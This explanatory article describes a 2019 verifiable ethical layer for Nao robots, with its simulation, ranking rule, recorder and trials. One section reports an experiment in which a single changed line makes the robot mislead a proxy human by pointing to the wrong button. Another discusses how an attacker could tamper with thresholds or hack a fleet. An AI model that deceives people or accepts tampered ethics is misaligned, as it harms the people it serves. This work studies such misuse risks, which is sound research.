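# Bremner, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield's Verifiable Ethical Layer for Robots

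## What earlier ethical robots could not do

*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), by Paul Bremner, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Alan Winfield, describes a robot controller with a separate ethical layer that checks proposed actions against ethical rules before the robot carries them out. Bremner and Winfield worked at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and Dennis and Fisher at the University of Liverpool. The four collaborated in Verifiable Autonomy, a project with funding from the British research council EPSRC. They argue that ethical reasoning in robots should be proactive, transparent and verifiable. They built such a layer, tried it on a small humanoid robot and used exhaustive search to check the code that ranks the options. They believe this is the first formally verified ethical robot, but add that this holds only in a simple laboratory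 scenario.

Bremner and colleagues take their sense of "ethical" from the philosopher James Moor, whose *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) sets out a scale he first published in 2006. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the balance before it pays out. An explicit ethical agent works from general principles, applies them to varied situations and resolves conflicts between them. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as adult humans do. Bremner and colleagues aim to build an explicit ethical agent and say that theirs is not a full one. They ask rather less of an explicit agent than Moor does. Theirs must hold its ethics in explicit form and use them to choose actions,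 but in their experiments it does so in only one kind of situation.

A consequentialist judges an action by its results, while a deontologist asks whether the purpose behind it conforms to a code of rules and duties. Bremner and colleagues see a difficulty in applying the deontologist's test to machines, because someone would have to attribute the right states of mind to the robot. Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* argues on practical grounds that a robot can estimate consequences by simulation, while it is much harder to see how to build one with an ethics of duty or virtue. The 2019 design also has rules, but they rank predicted results.

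Designers also have to decide how to build ethics into a robot. They can write it into the controller (top-down) or train a system to imitate acceptable behaviour, without necessarily representing the principle behind it (bottom-up). Bremner and colleagues chose the top-down approach because written rules suit both human readers and formal proof.

Most robot controllers fit a three-level scheme. The top level sets goals (fetch the beer from the fridge), the middle level breaks each goal into tasks (go to the fridge, open the door), and the lowest level turns tasks into motor movements. The idea of adding an ethical component to such a controller goes back to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, which designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. As Dennis and Fisher (2018) describe it in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, the governor intercepts any proposed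 use of lethal force, assembles evidence about the situation in logical form, and tests the proposal against prohibitions and obligations from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It vetoes the proposal if it breaks any prohibition or fails to meet any obligation. Otherwise, the governor searches for the weapon and release position likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage.

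Because such a governor is a separate module, engineers can examine it without examining the whole robot. But it only checks actions that other parts of the controller generate, so it can stop a robot from doing harm but cannot send it across a room to prevent harm unless they have already generated that action.

### Asimov's laws as test rules

Testing an ethical layer requires a code of ethics, and there is no agreed code for robots even in simple settings, so Bremner and colleagues used the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a person or, "through inaction", to let a person come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

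Nobody in this line of work defends Asimov's laws as a real ethics for robots. The laws can't settle a conflict within a single law, as when two people are in danger and the robot can reach only one. Moor points out that the First Law, taken literally, might oblige a household robot to roam the world preventing harm, or to obstruct its owner's plans whenever they carried some risk. Bremner and colleagues chose the laws because they are short, well known and already about robots, whereas a general theory such as utilitarianism would need adapting first. The strict order of the laws also lets experimenters predict visible behaviour when two laws conflict, such as a robot walking into danger because a human told it to. If the robot behaves as predicted, this shows that the machinery can carry out a given code, but not whether the code is a good one.

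### The e-puck trials

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. One e-puck was the ethical robot. A second, the proxy human, stood in for a person and could avoid obstacles but could not sense the hole. Every half second, a simulator on a linked laptop predicted what would happen to both robots over the next ten seconds under each of about 30 possible moves by the ethical robot.

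Winfield and colleagues propose a rule for choosing the robot's action. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself; otherwise it takes the one least dangerous to the human. They illustrate the rule with danger scores from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If the robot stands still, the score is 0 for the robot and 10 for the human, who falls into a hole. If it steps into her path, they collide at low speed and both score 4, so the rule selects this action.

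With one proxy human in danger, the ethical robot succeeded in every run. It drove close enough to the proxy human, also a robot, to set off that robot's obstacle avoidance and deflect it from the hole. The experimenters then added a second proxy human, also heading for the hole and equally far from it. Winfield's 2014 blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot* reports that, over 33 runs, the ethical robot saved one proxy human 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

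The robot had time to save at least one of the two proxy humans. The videos showed it setting off towards one, detecting the danger to the other almost at once, and turning, which Winfield calls dithering. The controller kept no state from one moment to the next, so nothing committed the robot to a rescue it had begun. Its successes owed a good deal to luck, because small differences in starting time and position sometimes led it to detect one danger first. The team had deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule, partly because Winfield thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it, and partly because they wanted to see how the robot would behave in a balanced dilemma.

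### A proof about a different program

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) tried to prove that such a robot makes the right choice. They used model checking, which searches exhaustively to test whether a stated property holds in every possible run of a model of a program. Their tool worked on Java, but the e-puck program was in Python, so they wrote a new version of the program. They also replaced the arena with a 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the middle, because the search requires a finite number of states. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

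The model checker confirmed that the robot always reached its goal. It could not confirm that the humans never fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person it needed to reach. It did confirm that a human never fell when the robot believed that the human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them. A probabilistic model checker then found that, across the whole scenario, the first human never fell and the second fell with probability 0.71875.

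Those numbers are very different from the results of the physical trials, in which the robot lost both proxy humans in 14 of 33 runs. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the cruder model, in which the robot crosses the grid in a single step and the humans advance at random instead of steadily. The second human's odds were bad because, in this set-up, the robot's first move always took it to the same far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and from there the hole blocked its way to that human.

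They had more success with the decision rule on its own. They gave it four abstract actions and every combination of four possible outcomes, and proved, for example, that it selects an action that drops a human into the hole only if all the others would too. This is a useful result about the order of priorities, but it applies to the rewritten program. The e-pucks had run the original, which chose actions by adding up weighted scores. Bremner and colleagues concluded that it is hard to extract an accurate model from ethical code deep inside a larger Python program.

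### Three laws in one number

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved to small humanoid Nao robots and covered all three laws. Their controller added an ethical layer to the three levels described above. This layer simulated each task, which here meant walking to a place in the arena, and gave it a single desirability score.

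The score starts from a safety value for the proxy human:

I = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the predicted final distance from the dangerous spot, and I rises from near 0 close to the danger to near 1 far from it. If I is above 0.75, the task's score combines the robot's own safety with a term that rewards obedience and penalises disobedience. If I is 0.75 or less, the score is I alone, so neither the order nor the robot's safety counts. The layer imposed the best task only when its score was at least 0.2 higher than the runner-up's, which stopped noise from making the robot switch back and forth between tasks. In four experiments, the robot kept itself safe when nothing else was at stake, walked into danger when ordered to, intercepted a proxy human at some risk to itself, and delayed an order until it had made the rescue.

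The robot behaved correctly, and the objections are to how it chose its behaviour. An inspector may want to know how near to the danger a person can come before the robot disregards everything else. The distance is about 36 centimetres, if d is in metres, but it is not among the settings, so the inspector has to calculate it from the formula. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that the line between implicit and explicit ethical agents may be a matter of degree. A robot whose priorities are set by the shape of a curve is some way towards the implicit end. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, an independent survey, calls this robot's ethics "extremely fragile", since a typing error could reverse its priorities without stopping the program from running. Arbitrary numerical values also hamper model checking, because they make the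 number of states to search infinite or at least very large.

A second weakness was where the options came from. The e-puck team had covered part of the arena with a grid of points and scored them all, which works only when there are few choices. On the Nao, the ordinary controller proposed both target locations and up to three points on the proxy human's path. Dennis and Fisher observe that this controller was therefore already implicitly using ethical considerations, outside the layer that was supposed to contain them. In their view, a layer that could request new options for itself would be the first concrete case of ethical proactivity. The Bristol group was then planning such a layer.

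Two systems from other groups had some of what the Bristol robots lacked. GenEth, by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, learns a principle from the judgements of professional ethicists and stores it in a form that can be used to explain each decision, so a bottom-up method can be transparent. Bremner and colleagues class its decisions as merely reactive because it had no simulator. *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof* (Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues, 2014) describes the other system; akrasia is the Greek word for acting against one's better judgement. In the paper's scenario, a robot guarding a prisoner of war comes under attack and must either retaliate or hold back. Bringsjord's group want the robot's operating system to detect such conflicts between goals and duties, which makes verification part of the running machine.

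### What the three properties require

Bremner and colleagues accept that a machine can reason about ethics without being proactive, transparent or verifiable. They argue that these properties make a machine more useful in the real world, where people must be able to see that a robot respects their values.

Proactive reasoning is "able to initiate action where inaction risks violating ethical principles". The second half of Asimov's First Law requires this, because a robot that only refrains from harm can still stand by while someone is hurt. A veto, however strict, is not proactive because it only removes options. The ethical layer has to generate and evaluate its own options, and the 2019 design includes a planner to do this.

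People with a stake in a robot's reasoning can inspect it directly if it is transparent, and it may also yield explanations they can understand. Bremner and colleagues want transparency for two reasons. People can trust a robot if they can check that its reasons agree with their own ethics, and accident investigators need to find the cause of an error before anyone can correct it. Data logging alone is not enough, because a complete record of the Nao's sensor readings and desirability scores would show which task the robot chose without giving a reason that a person would recognise as one. Bremner and colleagues want a reader to be able to follow the deduction from what the robot sensed to what it did, in terms close to those people use to justify their own actions.

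Reasoning is verifiable if one can prove that it follows a given code of ethics. Engineers already demand high standards of validation for safety-critical systems, and Bremner, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield extend this demand to what they call ethically-critical systems, meaning any that could damage a value the community considers important. Passing tests is weaker evidence than proof. The e-puck robot that always saved a single proxy human saved neither in 14 of 33 runs when there were two. The proof Bremner and colleagues have in mind covers every combination of information the decision code might receive. They think they can prove that a robot acts for the right reasons, but not that it always does the right thing, because the world outside the code is too unpredictable.

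## How the robot predicts harm and chooses an action

The ethical layer sits between the task and action levels of the controller and chooses the robot's next task. In the experiments of Bremner and colleagues, a task is a place in the arena for the ethical robot to walk to. The arena holds two objects, A, which is dangerous, and B, which is safe, and the task level always proposes both as destinations. The layer simulates what would happen to the ethical robot and to the proxy human (a second Nao) if the ethical robot walked to each. If every proposal would leave the proxy human too close to danger, a planner adds more tasks and the layer simulates those too. The layer then ranks all the tasks and passes the best one to the action level. It repeats this process about once a second, using the robots' new positions.

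### The simulation

The layer has to simulate several tasks in each cycle, so it uses a simple simulation that only extrapolates each robot's movement along a path. In the simulation, the ethical robot takes the shortest route to its target, steers round known obstacles, and stops if it comes within 0.5 metres of the proxy human or a dangerous object.

The simulation assumes that the proxy human walks in a straight line towards one of the objects. The layer infers which one by extending a line along the proxy human's direction of travel and taking the object closest to that line. The simulation also assumes that the proxy human does not know which objects are dangerous, avoids obstacles, and stops within 0.5 metres of the ethical robot. A rescue depends on this stopping distance because the ethical robot can only get in the way. It has no task for holding the proxy human back or calling out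 a warning. The simulation predicts that both robots will stop where their paths bring them within 0.5 metres of each other.

A robot could predict outcomes with less computation, for example by using a stored table of actions and their usual results. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, point out that a simulation can correctly predict outcomes in situations the robot has never encountered, and that with one, designers don't need to list every hazard in advance. In the 2019 arena, though, the designers still had to label the dangerous object.

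The straight-line assumption suits people who are not looking where they are going (Winfield's example is someone peering at a phone), but it can fail when the other person is also trying to predict what happens next. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes two experiments with robots that used a similar simulation. In one, a robot travelled down a corridor among five others that had only simple obstacle avoidance. Compared with a robot that only reacted, it covered a little more distance, but the chance of another robot coming within its safety radius fell to zero. In the other experiment, two robots with simulators approached each other and passed easily in four of five runs. In the remaining run, each predicted that the other would keep straight on, so both turned into each other's path and briefly dodged back and forth, as pedestrians sometimes do, before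 getting past.

Assuming that people are unaware of danger also raises a moral question, because someone who knows the risk may not want to be rescued. In some of Winfield's experiments, the robot called out "danger!" and let the proxy human walk on if it replied that it had understood. The 2019 layer has no such exchange. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a home-support robot that might check that its owner knows the dangers of smoking and then let them smoke. They also doubt that simulation can detect threats to a person's free will, or to privacy within a small group such as a family and its health workers. A robot with a broader code of ethics would need other kinds of evidence.

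From each simulated run, the layer takes five measures:

- the proxy human's distance from danger
- the ethical robot's distance from danger
- the ethical robot's distance from its objective
- how long the ethical robot would wait at an intercept point before the proxy human arrived
- how far the ethical robot would walk

Bremner and colleagues chose these measures for this arena and this code of ethics. Other applications would need different ones, but every measure must produce a number so that the layer can compare two tasks.

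### The planner

The planner runs only if every task from the controller would leave the proxy human closer to danger than a set threshold. Suppose the proxy human is heading for A. Sending the ethical robot to B would not stop the proxy human, and sending it to A would stop the proxy human only when it had nearly arrived. The planner therefore adds three intercept points on the proxy human's predicted path. The first, i1, is the earliest point that the ethical robot can reach in time, and i2 and i3 follow at equal intervals. In the trials, the ethical robot walked about twice as fast as the proxy human, which gave it a longer stretch of path to choose from.

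Bremner and colleagues kept the list short so that the robot could respond quickly and its reasoning would resemble a human's. Vanderelst and Winfield had cited research in which models of human decisions fitted best when based on people weighing no more than two or three strategies at once.

The planner makes the layer proactive. The controller generates actions that serve the robot's goals, so it would not generate a walk to an empty spot between the proxy human and A, which is useful only when the proxy human is about to come to harm. The layer now generates such points itself instead of relying on the controller, as it did in 2017, so engineers can again test the layer independently.

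The 2016 architecture paper sketched a more ambitious design, in which the robot uses the harm it predicts to search for a better option. For example, a robot that predicts it will hit someone with a door might warn her before opening it. The 2019 planner, however, responds only to predicted danger to the proxy human, and always by proposing three points on a line. It does not look for alternatives if the controller's tasks would all disobey an order or endanger the robot itself.

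Bremner and colleagues concede that this heuristic "does not generalize well". It works because they knew beforehand what the danger would be and that standing in the path would avert it. Points on a path would not help a robot whose patient was about to take the wrong medicine. Even in the arena, the three points are unlikely to include the best place to stand. Bremner and colleagues suggest that a future planner could use Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the results so far to decide which option to test next. They expect this to be difficult because the search needs a single overall score to improve, and the 2019 layer deliberately does not use one.

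### The ranking rule

When the proxy human has given an order, the layer compares tasks in pairs, using the measures in a fixed sequence:

1. The task that leaves the proxy human further from danger wins.
2. If they tie, the task that takes the ethical robot closer to its objective, the place named in the order, wins.
3. If they still tie, the task that leaves the ethical robot further from danger wins.
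4. If they still tie, the shorter walk wins when the proxy human is close to danger, and the longer wait at the intercept point wins when it is not.

The layer selects the task that ranks above every other. The first three steps of the ranking follow Asimov's three laws in order. Without a command, the layer skips the second step, so a destination that no one commanded the robot to reach does not affect the ranking.

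The fourth step consists of two rules that Bremner and colleagues added to the laws. Rule 4a applies when the proxy human is still far from danger. It favours a long wait because a robot that arrives early can still make the interception if the predicted path or timing was wrong. Rule 4b applies when danger is close. It favours a short walk because a walking Nao may fall over, and the risk grows with distance.

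Two tasks can tie without having equal values. Each of the first three measures has a threshold, and two tasks tie on a measure if both are good enough, which means beyond the threshold for a distance from danger and within it for the distance from the objective. If only one task is good enough, it wins. If neither is, the better value wins. For distances from danger, this is the same as cutting every value down to the threshold before comparing. If v(t) is the distance under task t and θ is the threshold, then task t₁ beats task t₂ when

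min(v(t₁), θ) > min(v(t₂), θ)

and they tie when the two sides are equal. The inequalities in the formal definition in the accepted manuscript run the other way, but Bremner and colleagues give this reading in their prose and supplementary material. They also assume that no two tasks ever have exactly the same value on a measure. The fourth step has no threshold, so under this assumption it always produces a winner.

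The thresholds are meant to stop small changes in sensor readings from altering the robot's behaviour, but they do this only among options that meet the threshold. If the threshold is 1.5 metres and one task would leave the proxy human 0.90 metres from danger and another 0.91 metres, the layer chooses the second, even if the robot must disobey an order and walk into danger. The 2017 controller switched tasks only when the new one was clearly better, but the 2019 ranking requires no such margin.

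Setting a threshold is also an ethical decision. For example, a higher threshold for the ethical robot's distance from danger makes the robot more inclined to protect itself. In most trials, both danger thresholds were 1.5 metres. Bremner and colleagues counted a robot as in danger only within 1 metre, and the extra half metre allowed for errors in the simulation. An inspector can read these distances directly from the settings, which was not possible with the 2017 controller.

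### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. The proxy human is heading for A, and nobody has given an order. Dashes mark values that are not needed for the ranking.

| Task | Proxy human's distance from danger | Ethical robot's distance from danger |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 m | – |
| B | 0.5 m | – |
| i1 | 1.9 m | 1.3 m |
| i2 | 1.6 m | 1.1 m |
| i3 | 0.9 m | – |

In this example, both danger thresholds are 1.5 metres and rules 4a and 4b are switched off. The controller's tasks, A and B, would both leave the proxy human within 1.5 metres of danger, so the planner adds the three intercept points as options. Two of these, i1 and i2, keep the proxy human far enough from danger, so they tie and rank above the other options. There is no order to consider, so the layer next compares the ethical robot's own distance from danger. Both i1 and i2 would leave the robot less than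 1.5 metres away, so the layer chooses the one with the greater distance, and the robot walks to i1.

With both thresholds lowered to 1 metre and the extra rules switched on, the planner still runs, and i1 and i2 still tie on the proxy human's distance. They now also tie on the ethical robot's distance, because both distances exceed 1 metre. The proxy human is still far from danger, so rule 4a applies, and the robot walks to i2 if i2 allows the longer wait.

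Rule 4a alone could not have produced this change, because at 1.5 metres the layer would have chosen an action based on the robot's own safety before reaching the fourth step. Bremner and colleagues made both changes together in their trials, and the Nao made the same two choices.

### Why the layer does not add up the measures

The e-puck robots had chosen their actions by a weighted sum, which can reproduce a strict order of priorities only with suitable weights. Suppose one task leaves the proxy human 1.4 metres from danger and the ethical robot 1.3 metres, while another leaves them at 0.9 and 2.5 metres. With thresholds of 1.5 metres, the ranking rule selects the first task because it is safer for the proxy human. With equal weights, the distances add up to 2.7 for the first task and 3.4 for the second, so the second scores higher. For the first task to score higher, the proxy human's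 distance must have more than 2.4 times the weight of the robot's. If the proxy human's distances differed by only a centimetre and the robot's stayed the same, that ratio would have to exceed 120.

Engineers in other fields choose such weights on purpose. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) describes a schedule in which completed work must always take priority over travel costs, and enforces this by multiplying the working time by a large constant. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) gives the general result that, for linear programs (optimisation problems with linear objectives and constraints), a weighted sum has exactly the same best solutions as a strict order of priorities if its weights are successive powers of a large enough number. In the usual constructions, though, the weights depend on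 the constraints of the particular problem, so weights that protect people in one arena might fail in another, and an inspector could not tell this from the weights alone. Dennis and Fisher argue that numerical optimisation makes ethical reasoning harder to inspect and verify, though they accept that such reasoning involves several objectives at once and that optimisation is a tempting way to handle them.

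A method can be readable without using a strict ordering. GenEth, which learns from ethicists' judgements, compares two actions by how much they differ on each ethical feature. Its principle might prefer an action that is much worse for privacy but slightly better for a patient's safety, and specify how large each difference has to be. The 2019 ranking cannot express this kind of trade-off, because below the threshold any gain in the proxy human's safety outweighs everything else.

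### Two people in danger

The ranking includes only one human's distance from danger, and Asimov's laws cannot settle which of two people to save. The e-pucks dithered in this situation in 2014, and Winfield reports that a Nao with the older controller did too. The Nao started midway between two danger zones, with a proxy human heading for each, and in three of five trials it set off towards one and then turned to the other. Winfield calls the robot "pathologically indecisive", partly because it re-evaluates everything, and may choose again, once a second. He adds that the controller would in practice favour the slower of the two people, an unintended side effect of its action-selection logic.

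The 2019 trials involve only one proxy human, but the new layer also starts afresh each second, and nothing in the ranking favours a rescue already under way. To handle two people, a designer would first have to choose how to combine their distances from danger. If the layer used the distance of whoever ends up closer to danger, saving one person would score no better than saving neither when the robot can save only one and the other ends up just as close to danger as if neither were saved. Using the average avoids this, but the two rescues may score almost the same, and small tracking errors could again send the robot back and forth.

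A reader's comment on Winfield's blog post quotes one solution from Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which a robot that faces two equal harms picks one at random and sticks to its choice. This would stop the dithering if the layer could remember what it had chosen. Someone would still have to decide that chance is an acceptable way to choose whom to save.

### One changed line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how easily a designer can turn a helpful robot into a harmful one. They imagined someone playing a shell game against a swindler, with help from a robot that can see which cup hides the ball. In the laboratory, they replaced the cups with two large buttons on the floor of an arena. One Nao robot, the assistant, had an ethical layer and knew which button was correct. A second Nao, the proxy human, did not know and walked towards a button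 chosen by the experimenters. The correct button brought a reward and the wrong one a penalty.

About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to the left or right button, and pointing to the left or right button. It inferred the proxy human's goal from its direction of movement and assumed that the proxy human would go wherever the assistant pointed. It then scored the predicted outcome for each robot with the same curve as in the 2017 controller, so that a robot scored higher the further it ended up from the wrong button. One line of code turned the proxy human's score, q_h, and the assistant's score, q_r, into an overall score Q. Vanderelst and Winfield tried three versions of this line:

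- ethical: Q = q_h
- competitive: Q = q_r
- aggressive: Q = −q_h

The assistant took the action with the highest Q if the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2.

With the ethical formula, the assistant did nothing if the proxy human was heading for the correct button, and otherwise waved its arms to point out the correct one. With the competitive formula, it went to the correct button itself whatever the proxy human did, and blocked the proxy human's way if both were heading there. With the aggressive formula, it pointed to the wrong button when the proxy human was about to choose the correct one, and did nothing when the proxy human was already heading for the wrong one. It never went to the correct button itself, because this formula did not include its own reward.

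Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", since helping and harming both require the robot to predict what a person will do. The experimenters had programmed the proxy human to follow the assistant's pointing, so the trials do not measure how easily such a robot could deceive a real person.

Vanderelst and Winfield changed their view of the remedy between two versions of their paper. In the 2016 version, they still advocated ethical robots, but argued that engineering cannot prevent misuse and that governance backed by legislation must do so. By 2018 they doubted that governance would be enough. A manufacturer might secretly build in unethical behaviour, and they mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a precedent. If a robot has adjustable ethics settings, a user or support engineer might choose harmful ones, by mistake or deliberately. They consider hacking the most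 serious risk, because an attacker could change the ethics of a whole fleet of driverless cars. Encryption would not stop someone who stole the keys. Hackers can also attack robots that have no explicit ethics, but Vanderelst and Winfield argue that a robot governed by a few ethical rules is much easier to turn into a weapon. They conclude that, even with strong governance, such risks "raise serious doubts over the wisdom of embedding ethical decision making" in safety-critical robots.

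The 2019 layer has no overall score for an attacker to reverse, but its thresholds are open to similar tampering. If someone set the threshold for the proxy human's distance from danger to zero, every task would count as safe enough for the proxy human. All tasks would then tie on the First Law and the planner would never run, while the robot would still obey orders and protect itself. Each threshold is labelled, so an inspector could find the change by checking the settings, but not by reading the rules alone.

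## What the robot records and what the Nao trials showed

Bremner and colleagues added a recorder to the ethical layer so that an inspector can find out why the ethical robot walked to a particular spot at a particular moment. An inspector who checks the thresholds learns only how the robot ranks tasks. The recorder, called an ethical black box after the flight recorders in aircraft, logs what the robot sensed, predicted, believed and decided, and when.

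A recorder is of limited use if the robot's decisions are not in a form people can read. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* gives the example of driverless cars with simple event recorders, whose data showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why. In 2019 Bremner and colleagues judged that it is often difficult to extract understandable reasons from a robot that maximises a numerical score, and virtually impossible if a neural network controls the robot. They also argue that outsiders should have access to the data, because the value of outside scrutiny outweighs fears about liability. Some partly autonomous vehicles already had recorders, but the manufacturers let only their own experts see the data.

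### A BDI agent in Python

The layer's decision rules form a BDI agent, a program that chooses actions by applying explicit rules to its stored beliefs, desires and intentions. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people reason about what to do. A belief is information, possibly wrong, about the agent's surroundings. A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal the agent is actively pursuing.

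Several programming languages for BDI agents already existed, but few roboticists knew them. Connecting a decision program in one language to a controller in another can also introduce errors. The team therefore wrote BDIPython, a library for Python, which roboticists use widely.

In BDIPython, an agent is an ordinary Python object and the rest of the robot's program is its environment. The agent keeps its beliefs in a dictionary, Python's structure for labelled data. For example, the belief task(i1) means that walking to intercept point i1 is an available task, and danger_close means that the proxy human is near danger. A second dictionary holds goals, but the ethical layer does not use it because it evaluates tasks rather than pursuing an outcome of its own.

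Each rule consists of two functions. The guard tests whether the rule applies, and the body runs if it does. A guard can combine beliefs with "and", "or" and "not", and can pass a value to the body, such as the name of the best task. The agent repeats a reasoning cycle of three steps:

1. It updates its beliefs, usually from sensor data.
2. It checks its goals and removes any it has achieved.
3. It selects the first rule in its list whose guard is true, and runs the body.

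One of the two decisions the layer makes using this cycle is whether to call the planner. If none of the controller's tasks is safe enough for the proxy human, the agent adds a belief that proactive tasks are needed, and this belief triggers a rule that calls the planner. The planner is a separate process, so calling it this way leaves a trace in the agent's beliefs that the recorder can log.

The other decision is which task to carry out. With the two added rules, 4a and 4b, switched on, the agent has two selection rules:

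- If it believes danger_close, and task x beats every other task when the shorter walk breaks ties, it adds the belief current_task(x).
- If it does not believe danger_close, and task x beats every other task when the longer wait breaks ties, it adds the belief current_task(x).

The action level then carries out the current task. The agent compares two tasks by checking the priorities in order, using a series of if-then-else statements. A programmer can read these statements, but the numbers they compare come from the simulation, which is ordinary Python code outside the agent. Bremner and colleagues do not list the simulated paths among the items they log. A reader of the log could see that the layer predicted a distance of, say, 0.6 metres, but might have to rerun the simulation to find out how it got that figure.

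### Reading a choice back from the log

The recorder stores these items, each with a time stamp:

- the location data from the tracking system
- the tasks that the layer considered
- the value of every measure for every task
- the agent's beliefs in each cycle
- the rule that the agent ran and, if the rule compares tasks, the result of each comparison
- the task that the layer passed to the controller

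A reader can use the record to work out why the ethical robot walked to A, the dangerous object, while the proxy human stood still. The last item for that moment is the choice of A. The comparison results show that A and B tied on the proxy human's distance from danger and that A won on distance from the ordered destination. The recorded measures explain the tie because the proxy human was safe under either task, and they explain A's win because only A was within the threshold for reaching the destination. The layer compared destinations because the agent's beliefs included an order from the proxy human. The reader can conclude that the robot walked towards danger because a human had told it to and no human was at risk.

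The list does not include the thresholds, so a reader can see the result of a comparison but needs the robot's settings to check it. The amount of data could also make checking difficult. With five tasks, each decision involves ten pairs. In the trials, the proxy human took about 50 seconds to walk a metre, so at one decision a second, a log of that metre could cover 50 decisions and 500 pairs.

Bremner and colleagues took their descriptions of the robot's decisions directly from such logs, so the logs contain enough information for people who know the program well to describe those decisions. The researchers did not test whether anyone else could understand the logs.

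### The five trials

Two Naos started on one side of a 3 by 2.5 metre arena, with objects A and B on the other. Four cameras tracked reflective markers on the robots and objects 30 times a second, and the robots relied on this tracking even to avoid collisions. The experimenters had labelled A dangerous and B safe in advance, and their script determined whether the ethical robot's destination counted as an order. The trials therefore tested how the robot decides when it has good information, not whether it could recognise a hazard or understand a spoken command.

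The team had found by experiment that one decision a second let the robot react in time without overloading the Nao's controller. The proxy human walked at about 0.02 metres per second and the ethical robot at about 0.04, so they moved only about 2 and 4 centimetres between decisions, while a person strolling at 1 metre per second would move a metre.

The first four trials repeated the 2017 experiments using the new layer, with rules 4a and 4b switched off. The experimenters changed only the robots' destinations and whether the ethical robot was under orders.

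In the self-preservation trial, the proxy human stood still and the ethical robot's own controller gave it A as its destination. Nobody was in danger and there was no order, so the choice depended on the ethical robot's distance from danger. A was inside the 1.5-metre threshold and B was not, so the robot abandoned A, walked to B and stopped half a metre from it.

The obedience trial differed only in that the proxy human had ordered the robot to go to A. A met the 0.5-metre threshold for reaching the ordered destination and B did not, so the robot chose A without comparing the two for its own safety. The robot walked to A and stopped half a metre away, well within the 1 metre that the team counted as dangerous.

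In the third trial, "save human", the proxy human set off for A, while the ethical robot was to go to B without being ordered to. As in the first version of the worked example above, i1 and i2 tied on the proxy human's safety, and the layer chose i1 because it would keep the ethical robot further from danger.

The rescue succeeded, but the ethical robot approached the proxy human from the side instead of standing in its path. This happened because the simulated walking times were inaccurate and the target point shifted as the layer replanned. The robot still came close enough to make the proxy human stop. The recorder logs both the predicted waiting times and the robots' later positions, so an investigator could use it to measure the timing error.

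The ethical robot then walked to B, which Bremner and colleagues describe as its remaining goal. The trial cannot show that the goal made a difference, because the ranking does not include a destination unless someone has ordered the robot to go there, and B was also the safer of the two objects.

In the fourth trial, "save human and obey", the proxy human again walked towards A and had also ordered the ethical robot to go there. Going straight to A would have left the proxy human too close to danger, so the layer rejected that task on the first comparison despite the order. The ethical robot intercepted the proxy human and then, with nobody else in danger, walked to A as ordered.

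Bremner and colleagues do not say explicitly which intercept point the layer chose this time. They report that the robot's initial behaviour was the same as in the third trial, which suggests i1. Their ranking rule, however, should have favoured i2, because both points are too far from A to count as reaching it and i2, being further along the path, is nearer to A. The log should show which point the layer chose, and the team has put its experimental data in a public archive.

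The fifth trial repeated the rescue without an order, but with the added rules switched on. The experimenters also halved the distance that counted as dangerous, to 0.5 metres, and lowered both danger thresholds to 1 metre, so that these rules could take effect in the small arena. As in the second version of the worked example, i1 and i2 now tied on all the laws that applied, and rule 4a selected i2 for its longer wait. This time the ethical robot met the proxy human on its path, because the spare time and frequent replanning made up for the errors in the predicted walking times. However, it intercepted the proxy human much closer to A, which would leave less room for a second attempt if the first failed.

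No trial was designed to test rule 4b, which favours a short walk when the proxy human is already close to danger. The robot has the least time to correct a mistake in that situation.

The first four trials are good evidence that the layer can apply the order of priorities on a physical robot. Running the same program, the robot avoided A, walked to A when ordered to, and put off the order when someone needed help. The trials are much weaker evidence of reliability, because Bremner and colleagues present only one demonstration of each. They call it representative of several runs with the same settings, but don't give the number of runs or a success rate. By contrast, Winfield shows the paths from all five runs of a rescue with the earlier Nao controller. A success rate would be especially useful for the third trial, where the robot's timing was wrong and a larger error might have let the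 proxy human get past.

The proxy human was also easier to rescue than a person might be. It stopped when the ethical robot came near, and Bremner and colleagues don't describe it trying again to reach A after the ethical robot moved on. A person who stopped to avoid a collision might well start walking again. The trials also never had more than one proxy human to save.

### The recorder after 2019

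The idea of the recorder predates the 2019 layer. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that all robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder to continuously log sensor data and the system's internal status. They argued that investigators would need it to establish responsibility for accidents, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without it. Two years later, in UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield argued that the law should require such a device in all robots and some other AI systems.

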